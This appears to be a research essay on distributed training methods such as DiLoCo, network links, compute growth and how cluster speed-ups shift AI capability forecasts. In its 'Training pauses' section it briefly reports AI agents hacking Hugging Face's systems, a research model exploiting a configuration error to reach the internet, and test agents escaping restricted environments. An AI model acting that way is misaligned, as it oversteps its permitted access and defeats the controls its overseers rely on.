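Two later studies tested larger models or more groups: *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) and *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026). The table gives one main comparison from each study. Lower is better for perplexity and loss, which measure prediction error, and higher is better for benchmark scores.

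| Study | Parameters | Groups | H | Traffic saved | DiLoCo against ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DiLoCo* | 150 million | 8 | 500 | 500× | Perplexity 15.02 against 15.30 |
| *Streaming DiLoCo* | 1 billion | 2 | 100 | 400× | Loss 2.45 against 2.45 |
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 4 | 30 | Over 100× | Loss 2.096 against 2.090 |
| *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* | 5 billion | 8 | 24 | About 100× | Text benchmarks 69.8 against 70.1 |

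The 2023 comparison makes DiLoCo look better than it was because the ordinary run in the table, which used the same amount of computation, had a batch eight times the usual size. With the usual batch and eight times as many steps, ordinary training reached a perplexity of 14.72, though it would have taken eight times as long. Adding groups to DiLoCo also brought diminishing returns. Going from 8 to 64 used eight times as much computation but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

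Charles and colleagues provide the best evidence on how DiLoCo's effect on quality changes with scale. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight groups, tuned the settings for each, and used the results to choose settings for models of 4 billion and 10 billion. With eight groups, the loss was 3.9 percent higher than with ordinary training for the smallest model but only 1.1 percent higher at 2.4 billion parameters. With two groups, DiLoCo was slightly better than ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters and above.

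The researchers conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to ordinary training as models grow, but their largest runs with four groups do not fit that pattern. Loss was 0.26 percent higher than in ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27 percent higher at 4 billion and 0.29 percent higher at 10 billion. The curves fitted to the smaller models had implied that four groups would match ordinary training at around 4 billion. The differences in loss are tiny, and better settings might remove them. But the study has no results for eight groups above 2.4 billion parameters, so it only weakly supports using many groups at the frontier.

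Offsetting the penalty takes more compute. On the study's curve for ordinary training, a model with 1.1 percent higher loss needs about 25 percent more compute to catch up. That is a little under two months of growth in compute at Epoch AI's estimate of four- to fivefold a year. With four groups at 10 billion parameters, the model needs about 6 percent more, or two weeks of growth.

Other teams have had less success. Acker and colleagues found in 2025 that their version of DiLoCo produced worse models than ordinary training. Google's 2026 paper acknowledges this result. The mixed results across teams suggest that DiLoCo needs careful tuning.

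### A gain that faster links would not provide

In the version of DiLoCo that Google published in 2026, groups of chips no longer wait for one another. A central program merges the updates that have arrived, so a broken chip stops only its own group. In a simulated cluster of 1.2 million chips, each of which failed about once a year, ordinary training did useful work for 58 percent of the available time, even with software that let it continue on the remaining chips. DiLoCo with eight groups did useful work for 88 percent of the time.

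That is a 1.5-fold gain, equal to three or four months of growth in training compute. With 150,000 chips, the share rose only from 88 to 98 percent, worth less than a month of that growth. The failure rate was an assumption, and a cluster with more reliable chips would gain less. But in very large clusters, DiLoCo may be more useful for containing failures than for reducing network traffic.

The groups don't need identical chips either. Google combined two generations of its own chips in one run, and the benchmark scores were similar to those from a version in which fast groups waited for slow ones. A developer could therefore add older chips to a run, which would raise the number of chips in the compute identity rather than their utilization.

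### The largest runs between data centers and over the internet

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that Google trained across four US regions. The links between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which ordinary data center connections can supply. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronization, but a company with dedicated fibre would not run conventional training over such slow links. In a simulation with eight data centers, DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training.

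Google may not have adopted the method for its main models. In July 2026, *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) still described it as research. Training the 5-billion-parameter model in the table took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/17,000 of the compute used for Grok 4.

Smaller companies have trained models over the public internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the largest of these runs at 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. One of them, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, had 10 billion parameters and used DiLoCo with H = 100. Its groups trained for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes synchronizing, so communication still took 16 percent of the time.

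Newer methods try to shorten that wait. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the exact average across all groups with an approximate one and overlaps part of the exchange with training. In its experiments, chips spent much more of their time computing, and the models were comparable or close to those from standard DiLoCo.

At the end of 2025, Covenant AI was carrying out a larger run, training a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. Its network delivered about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, roughly 1/300 of Epoch AI's estimate for the largest data centers.

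Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because the chips that generate attempts at tasks need only occasional updates to the model and send back only text. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect combined the output of more than 800 machines to train a 32-billion-parameter model. Asynchronous training lets the machines keep generating from a model two to five updates old while they receive the new parameters.

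Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in decentralized training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both rates continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that it will catch up this decade, mainly because these projects would struggle to gather enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, had enough computing power at its peak for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A network with about $30 billion of equipment, as much as Bitcoin's, could reach 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but frontier runs would have grown by the time anyone built it.

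Splitting training across more groups also lowers the model's quality. From the results of Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI calculates that going from one group to eight lowers quality as much as a 1.5-fold cut in compute. This is more than the 25 percent above, partly because the comparison starts from DiLoCo with a single group, which did slightly better than ordinary training. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 groups would need six times the compute of a centralized run to match its quality, which is more than a year of growth in frontier training compute. No one has tested that extrapolation, and the penalty might shrink for larger models.

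### Ordinary training across several sites

A company that owns all its sites can avoid this loss of quality by connecting them with enough fibre for ordinary training. The traffic between sites depends on the size of the model, not the number of chips, because each site sends only the sum of its chips' gradients. In the Llama example, the 1,080 gigabits per second between the two sites is less than the combined network bandwidth of three of the 16,384 GPUs.

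Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* analyses a much larger case, a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Light would take 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 kilometres of fibre joining them. The run would train a model with 72 trillion parameters in 100 days, using 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4.

With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, training takes 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. Each step's gradients total about 1.15 million gigabits. A link of 6 million gigabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, could carry them in 190 milliseconds. The fibre delay brings the total to a little over 210 milliseconds, less than 5 percent of a step. Even if none of this communication overlapped with arithmetic, the 100-day run would take at most five days longer.

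Epoch AI estimates that this network would cost $410 million, compared with $90 billion to build the data centers and another $150 billion for the GPU racks, so a developer has little reason to accept a worse model to save on fibre.

The result depends on the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from measurements by Bergsma and colleagues. If the critical batch size were a tenth as large, each step would last about half a second, and synchronization would lengthen the run by up to 45 percent. More bandwidth could shorten the transfer, but the 24 milliseconds of fibre delay would still add 5 percent. DiLoCo would then be worth considering even for a company with plenty of fibre, because the groups would synchronize only once every H steps.

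Some developers already train across buildings or sites. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several data center buildings using ordinary data parallelism. Epoch AI infers from the estimated size of the run that it probably used two to four buildings close together. Nvidia has tested the same approach on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, and Microsoft plans a network that joins its large AI sites for training. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses until they can no longer get enough power in one place, because a run at many sites is harder to manage and has more points of failure.

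### Which links software can replace

Software can replace very fast links between distant sites, at least for a handful of groups, but it is much less useful as a substitute for the network inside a data center. In Meta's run, 128 copies of the model exchanged gradients, which took about 0.4 seconds of each six-second step if none of the exchange overlapped with computation. Meta would have had to make each copy a separate DiLoCo group to eliminate nearly all of that traffic. This would have made the run at most 7% faster, while Epoch AI's rough rule implies that 128 groups would need about 2.6 times the compute to produce an equally good model. Even if the rule greatly overstates the penalty, Meta would probably have lost more than it gained.

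DiLoCo doesn't reduce the exchanges inside a layer, because each group still trains in the ordinary way. In the earlier example of an 80-billion-parameter model with the work split eight ways, data parallelism moved 1.1 trillion words per step and tensor parallelism moved 450 trillion. Exchanging gradients once every 100 steps would cut the combined traffic by about 0.2 percent. Chips can't postpone the tensor-parallel exchanges, or the expert traffic in a mixture-of-experts model, because the next calculation depends on them.

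Compression can help with some of the traffic that can't be delayed. The company Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model over the internet with pipeline parallelism and shrank the data passed between blocks of layers by up to a factor of 100. This kind of traffic also slows larger models less, because doubling the number of values that represent each token doubles the data sent but roughly quadruples the arithmetic in each layer. But developers can already send pipeline traffic over their slower links, so compressing it does little to reduce the need for fast ones.

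DiLoCo might also help with latency by reducing the number of steps rather than the traffic. Each group's steps still follow one another, so the latency wall remains, but Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo works best with larger batches than ordinary training does. Their fitted curves put the best batch for a 10-billion-parameter model at about three times the ordinary size with two groups, and about twice with one. If that advantage held at the frontier, the outer optimizer could allow larger runs even in a single data center, where the same fast links would still carry the traffic inside each layer.

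## From a faster cluster to the growth of training compute

Developers can speed up a cluster with better links or with software that communicates less, such as DiLoCo. Either change gives a one-time gain in training compute. The time saved depends on how long ordinary growth would have taken to supply the same increase.

### Where the growth came from

Epoch AI studied 63 models released since 2018, each among the ten largest by training compute at release. It fitted a yearly growth rate to each of three factors in the compute identity. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, and the last column gives each factor's share of that sum.

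| Factor | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | About 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | About 33% |
| Peak speed of each chip | 1.41× | About 27% |

The three rates multiply to only 3.6-fold growth a year, while training compute grew 4.2-fold. Epoch AI attributes the difference to missing data, since developers often disclose one factor and not another. Among models with data on all three factors, the product of those factors grew 4.3-fold a year.

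Utilization contributed little to the growth in training compute. Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models, and their utilization rose about 1.1-fold a year, with a 90 percent range of 1.0 to 1.2. That would account for 7 percent of the growth, with a range of 0 to 12 percent. At that rate, utilization takes more than seven years to double, while the number of chips doubles in 16 months. The recent runs described earlier, at 41 percent for Llama 3 and 21 percent for Beam, show no sign of a faster rise.

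The 7 percent could still understate the contribution of better links. Utilization falls as clusters grow unless something offsets the loss, yet it held steady or rose while the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, so better links and software must have offset it. Without them, developers would have wasted part of the growth attributed to extra chips in the table. This is stronger evidence that better links keep growth from slowing than that they speed it up.

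### Growth rates in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and that a dollar spent on chips buys 1.49 times as much peak performance each year. Multiplying the last two rates gives 5.2-fold annual growth in compute, which leaves no room for a large rise in utilization. This is only a rough check because the rates cover different years.

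Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models are scarce after early 2025, so the fivefold rate is weak evidence about the newest models. Figures for computing capacity are more recent, and most show slower growth.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier models | 5× | Since 2020 |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | 4× | 2024 and 2025 |
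| Capacity of the largest single data center | 3.3× | Since August 2024 |
| World's stock of AI computing capacity | 3× | 2025 |
| Capacity of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |

The third row is converted from Epoch AI's finding that the record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months. In November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis held the record, with a peak speed equal to that of 1.5 million H100s. That is more than twice the 700,000 in the earlier estimate of what one site could train. A three-month run there at 40 percent utilization could reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

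OpenAI's capacity is the best documented because the company disclosed that its data centers drew 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into a 17-fold rise in computing power over two years.

Leading developers can grow faster than the rest of the industry only until they use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 percent and quadrupled their capacity each year while the world's tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80 percent within five. After that, their capacity could grow only as fast as the world's.

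Their spending shows no such slowdown yet. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### Converting a speed-up into months

Suppose training compute multiplies by g every year, and faster links multiply it once by s. Without the links, developers would reach the same level after t years of growth, where gᵗ = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the time saved:

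**years gained = ln(s) / ln(g)**

The table applies this to three speed-ups. One is 1.25×, the gain from removing exposed communication that takes up a fifth of a run. Another is 2.7×, the top result of Lightmatter's simulation.

| Speed-up | At 5× growth a year | At 3× | At 2× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25× | 1.7 months | 2.4 months | 3.9 months |
| 2× | 5.2 months | 7.6 months | 12 months |
| 2.7× | 7.4 months | 10.8 months | 17.2 months |

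The same speed-up saves more time when compute grows slowly, because an equal increase from chips, money and longer runs would take longer. The share of the wait it saves stays the same. A hundredfold increase in compute takes 34 months if compute grows fivefold a year and 80 months if it grows twofold. Doubling the speed of the cluster removes 15 percent of the wait in both cases.

The time saved depends on how fast training compute is growing just before developers reach the target, which may differ from the rate when they install the links. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year through 2028 and twofold a year after that. Links that double training speed in 2027 would then bring forward a level of compute expected in mid-2028 by five months and one expected in 2031 by a year.

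For links to raise the growth rate, developers would need a new gain every year. Raising annual growth from fivefold to sixfold takes an extra 1.2-fold gain each year. At that rate, a developer that starts at 40 percent utilization would reach 60 percent in a little over two years and 100 percent, which is impossible, in five. Links also have to improve just to keep utilization steady as chips get faster.

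The fivefold trend already includes past improvements in links. A forecaster who extends that trend and then moves the date months earlier for the next ordinary upgrade counts the upgrade twice. The date should move only if an improvement is larger than usual.

The gain may also arrive gradually, because an owner can't add co-packaged optics to chips already in use. If a developer triples its capacity in a year and all the new chips train 1.25 times as fast, its fleet becomes only 1.17 times as productive as it would have been with ordinary links. But a frontier run on the newest cluster would get the full 1.25-times speedup.

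### What developers do with the speed-up

In the example at the start, a rise in utilization from 40 to 50 percent lets a developer make a 100-day run either 25 percent larger or 20 days shorter. The 25 percent increase equals about 51 days of growth in training compute at the fivefold rate. Finishing early saves more time than enlarging the run only if the original run would take more than about 250 days.

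The developer could also buy 80,000 chips instead of 100,000 and get the same model on the same day. At the system price used earlier, that saves $800 million to $1 billion. The savings don't lead to more capable models sooner unless the developer spends them on other AI work.

Most of a developer's research compute goes to work other than the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6 percent of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its competitor MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending, estimated partly from assumed utilization and rental prices, but all three companies show the same pattern despite differing greatly in size.

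OpenAI's 2024 spending is some evidence against the idea that low utilization holds back the largest models. OpenAI could have doubled its spending on final training runs that year by cutting its other research compute by about a tenth, but it evidently thought the experiments were worth more. Moving money between budgets would not always have been enough, because a single run also needs enough chips in one cluster. But a developer with this much room to enlarge its final runs does not have to wait for better network links to do so.

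Faster links might instead bring more capable models sooner by speeding up experiments, but the gain there is probably smaller. Small experiments need few chips and can often stay inside one fast-link group, and Denain and Wu note that research loses time to failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. If final runs take 10 percent of research compute and only those runs become twice as fast, the developer frees 5 percent of its research compute.

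Companies can also use the freed chips to serve customers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for generated text appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Companies can also rent out their chips. In 2026, xAI, the company with the reported 11 percent utilization, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic, which will pay up to $15 billion a year for it and part of Colossus 2.

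### Chips, power and money

A 25 percent rise in utilization gives 25 percent more compute whether chips, power or money is scarcest. A shortage of any of them makes better links more attractive, because other ways to get that compute become slower or more expensive.

Chips were scarce in 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30 percent that year. But supply can also jump. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, doubled its shipments of computing power from the second quarter to the third, reaching the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Three months of such growth would provide more extra compute than most plausible improvements in network links.

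Power takes longer to add, since a gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. Fernandez and colleagues found that chips waiting for data draw nearly as much power as busy ones. At a site that has reached its electrical limit, a 1.25-fold speed-up therefore allows as much extra training as a 25% increase in power would.

Financing has been less of an obstacle than the sums involved suggest. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centers and chips for Anthropic, which had annualized revenue of less than $9 billion when it announced the plan. Lenders accepted much of the risk because Broadcom and Google promised to cover part of the losses if payments stopped. Lenders charged 8.5 percent interest instead of 5.75 percent on debt without Broadcom's promise, partly because that debt would also be repaid last.

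The whole industry may not be able to keep borrowing, even though one company has succeeded. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital spending of five large cloud companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Once the leading developers have absorbed most of the world's chips, fourfold growth would require total spending to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. If it doesn't, the columns for slower growth in the table of months gained apply.

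### Data and the length of runs

Larger runs need more training text, which network links cannot supply. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute, so a run with 25 percent more compute needs about 12 percent more text. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 260 trillion tokens, 16 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B used. Faster text generation could help developers produce synthetic data, but that data would have to be good enough to train on.

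Developers also have a reason to stop lengthening their runs. A company that starts a month later has a month less to train, but it can begin with better algorithms and chips. If the two together improve by a factor of r each year, the length that gives the best model on a fixed date is:

**best length in years = 1 / ln(r)**

Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold, so r, the combined yearly improvement, is about 4 and the best length for a training run is 8.6 months. Uncertainty about those rates gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would reach the best length around May 2027, with a 90 percent range from August 2025 to September 2029.

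If nothing replaces the growth in run length, training compute will grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Doubling the speed of a cluster would then save 6.5 months instead of 5.2. A 1.25-fold speed-up could also replace about eight months of growth in run length. The speed-up would not change the 8.6-month limit, which depends only on how fast technology improves.

Lockwood reports that some companies have already turned to shorter runs, so the limit may have little effect on them. For these companies, run length stopped contributing to the growth of training compute earlier than Epoch AI's trend implies.

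### Lead times

Bigger projects take longer to build. Edelman and Ho, researchers at Epoch AI, estimate how long a developer waits between planning a model and releasing it, given what limits construction at each scale.

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
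| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho conclude that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times, although a caveat at the end of their essay implies eight months. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase at once, because they want to see what each step earns before they fund the next. Longer lead times delay that information, which slows scaling. Edelman and Ho expect this to delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

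A faster cluster can be smaller and still do the same amount of training. By the one-year rule, a 2.7-fold speed-up would cut the lead time by about five months, or by a little over three if each tenfold increase adds eight months instead of a year. This saving is part of the time that links gain when growth is slow, so it should not be added to the months in the earlier table.

Later figures give some reason to doubt the forecast. Edelman and Ho based it on OpenAI's spending on compute growing 2.2-fold a year, but by late 2026 that spending was growing threefold a year. They expected Meta's Hyperion data center to pass 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects the site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice that of Colossus 2. The slowdown could still come when developers need new chip factories, which no company can build in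 the 122 days xAI took to build Colossus.

Lead times also affect total capacity more directly than they affect the size of a single run. Edelman and Ho thought developers could keep enlarging runs fivefold a year for another one or two years by using a larger share of their chips for training.

### Training pauses

Some delays have nothing to do with hardware. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its security. Its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold then.

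A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's explanation that its own test agents had found ways out of their restricted environments and that it had then closed those escape routes.

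Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* reports that Anthropic also halted some of its reinforcement learning. The company's stock-market filing later revealed a longer delay. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic postponed a new frontier model's pre-training, the main stage of learning from text, by more than a month while it improved protection against theft. New models still appeared despite the pauses, and by mid-November Epoch AI had tested newer ones from both companies, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

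The months-gained formula can also convert a delay into the speed-up it would cancel. At fivefold growth, a delay of 11 days cancels a speed-up of about 5 percent, and a delay of 30 days cancels one of about 14 percent. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, which would cancel a 12 percent speed-up. That probably overstates the loss, because the pauses covered only some kinds of training and the company could use its chips for other work. A cluster made 25 percent faster would need 100 days of training to make up 25 lost days.

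New safeguards can also keep using compute long after training resumes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20 percent as much compute as the text generation it monitors. Faster links would have to speed up monitored text generation 1.2-fold to restore the earlier output. This overhead does not apply to pre-training, but it does apply to reinforcement learning, where models spend much of their time generating text.

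## From more compute to earlier forecast dates

Reaching a given amount of training compute two months early does not necessarily bring a given capability forward by two months, because capability also depends on algorithms. Developers keep finding algorithms that produce an equally good model with less compute. Forecasters combine compute and algorithmic progress into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the improvement in algorithmic efficiency. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute.

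Faster clusters directly increase training compute. They may also lead to better algorithms, because researchers test new ideas by running experiments on AI chips. A speed-up moves a forecast date further if this second effect is strong.

Forecasts based on compute are older than today's language models. The forecasting group AI Futures Project recounts some of their history in *AI Futures Model* (2025). In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a model comparable to the human brain. Her median date for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution was 2050. Tom Davidson later modelled how AI would speed up research on software and hardware. In his report for Open Philanthropy, he guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. His model first predicted general human-level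 AI in 2040. With newer data, it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s, because compute and algorithms both improved faster than he had expected.

### Time horizon as a function of compute

Newer forecasting models use measured AI performance instead of comparisons with the brain. Many use an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that the horizon at 50 percent success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates how this trend would change if compute grew more slowly.

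Their model has two equations:

**time horizon = F(A × C)**

**yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

C is training compute, E is the compute researchers use for experiments, and A is the efficiency of algorithms. F can be any smooth function. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to more experiments, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experimental compute grows steadily, this ratio settles at a constant, and the growth rate of A is then λ/β times that of E. The researchers cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. On that estimate, ten times as much experimental compute eventually makes algorithms about nine times as efficient.

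If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, the two equations combine into one:

**growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute**

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent. OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates from 2018 to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

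The steady growth of compute and horizons over the same years doesn't by itself show that one drives the other, because research staff and spending also grew. The conclusion that halving compute growth would halve horizon growth assumes that experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that includes research staff, whose numbers at OpenAI grew 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

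They used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. Models in a family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods, so differences in their horizons should come mainly from compute. The researchers inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also measured the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

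Fitting a single slope to all 30 data points gave an R² of 0.906, where 1 would mean that every combination of family and benchmark followed the same straight line exactly. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the larger models with too little text for their size. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

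The adjusted slope is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8. A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, gives a higher figure. The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute. Its 30 points amount to fewer than 30 independent observations, because the same few models recur across benchmarks. A curve with diminishing returns fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.972.

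Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in 2025. In these projections, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. They forecast that AI will complete one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

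The delay is longer at 80 percent reliability because that horizon starts shorter, so more of the remaining growth falls in the slow period. Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays. For one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability, the delay is two years in the main forecast and seven years with diminishing returns.

OpenAI's plans have changed since then, and recent models' horizons have grown faster than the seven-month trend, so the calendar dates are already doubtful. The forecast is more useful for showing how strongly distant milestones depend on compute growth.

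### What a doubling of compute is worth

The results below apply the same equations to a one-time gain. This extends the model of Whitfill and colleagues, who did not make this calculation.

Suppose faster infrastructure permanently doubles the useful output of all of a developer's research chips. Doubling training compute raises the logarithm of the horizon by γ × ln 2. Doubling experimental compute eventually raises it by another γ × (λ/β) × ln 2 through better algorithms. Dividing the total by the horizon's normal growth rate gives the time saved:

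**years gained = ln 2 / growth rate of compute**

The growth rate here is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. At fivefold yearly growth, the gain is 5.2 months, the same as the months-gained formula gives for reaching a level of training compute. The slope γ cancels out. If capability rises faster with compute than the Llama and Qwen data suggest, the doubling produces a larger jump, but ordinary growth also raises capability proportionally faster, so the gain in months stays the same.

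If λ/β is 0.95, about 2.7 months of the gain come from the larger training run and arrive as soon as the developer finishes that run. The other 2.5 months come from better algorithms and take longer. A little over half of them arrive within five months if λ is 1, or ten months if λ is 0.5.

Extra compute may take longer to improve algorithms than the model implies. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guesses that if AI companies stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow by half. For the same slowdown, the model implies about 7 months with λ at 1 and 15 months with λ at 0.5. If the commenter is right, progress may also respond slowly when companies add compute.

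A network upgrade that speeds up only the largest training runs would bring the forecast date forward by 2.7 months instead of 5.2, because experiments would be no faster. This case matters because many experiments already fit inside one fast-link group. A more realistic 1.25-fold speed-up of the same runs alone would bring the date forward by less than a month.

The result also depends on what drives algorithmic progress. The table shows the eventual gain from doubling all research compute while compute grows fivefold a year.

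| What drives algorithmic progress | Time gained |
|---|---|
| Experimental compute alone | 5.2 months |
| Experimental compute and research staff | 4.5 months |
| Neither; algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year regardless | 2.9 months |

The second row uses the staff growth and weights from Whitfill and colleagues' alternative version. The third uses their estimate of the pace of algorithmic progress, which is very uncertain. The estimate's 95 percent interval runs from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year, which would make the gain 3.7 months at the slowest pace and 1.6 months at the fastest.

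A doubling would save much more time after a slowdown. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that the compute of the largest training systems will grow only 1.4-fold a year once spending stops rising, down from 3.55-fold. If experiments alone drive algorithms, a doubling would then eventually save about 25 months. Another commenter, who counts chip production instead of spending, expects 1.56-fold growth, which would reduce the saving to 19 months. The part of the saving that comes through algorithms would also arrive more slowly. At 1.4-fold growth, about half of that part would take two to four years to appear.

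### Compute in the AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project's model also relies on compute, but it gives a larger role to AI that speeds up research. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it.

In the model, effective compute determines how much coding AI can automate. Automated coding lets researchers set up experiments faster, but they still need chips to run them. How much they learn from each experiment depends on research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. AI gradually takes over this work too. Software improvements from this research raise effective compute, and the loop repeats.

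Two revisions to the model indicate how much compute matters to the forecast. An earlier version counted labour as the only input to software progress. According to AI Futures Project, adding experimental compute as an input moved the forecast date of a milestone similar to the Automated Coder back by about a year. Projecting slower growth in compute and staff moved it back by about another year. In most of the model's simulations, however, most of the progress toward human-level AI comes from software.

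Neither the 2025 description nor the August 2026 update lists utilization or link speed as an input. A user would have to represent faster links by raising the projected amounts of compute. Those projections are already rough. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, writes in the update that the group had not revised them since December and that he had since come to expect more investment in AI.

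The AI Futures Project added a simulation of the leading model's training run in that update. In the forecast, software improvements now help only after a developer has trained a model with them, which makes the fastest scenarios less likely. Faster links could shorten that training. If retraining takes 90 days, a 1.25-fold speed-up would let developers use each set of improvements 18 days sooner.

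Such a gain is small compared with the uncertainty about other inputs. In the group's simplest method, Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers twice as fast, that the increase over normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The increase has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If it doubled every 3.5 months, as the group calculates from surveys of Anthropic's staff, this would take 15 months. The six-month difference is larger than the time saved by doubling all research compute at fivefold growth.

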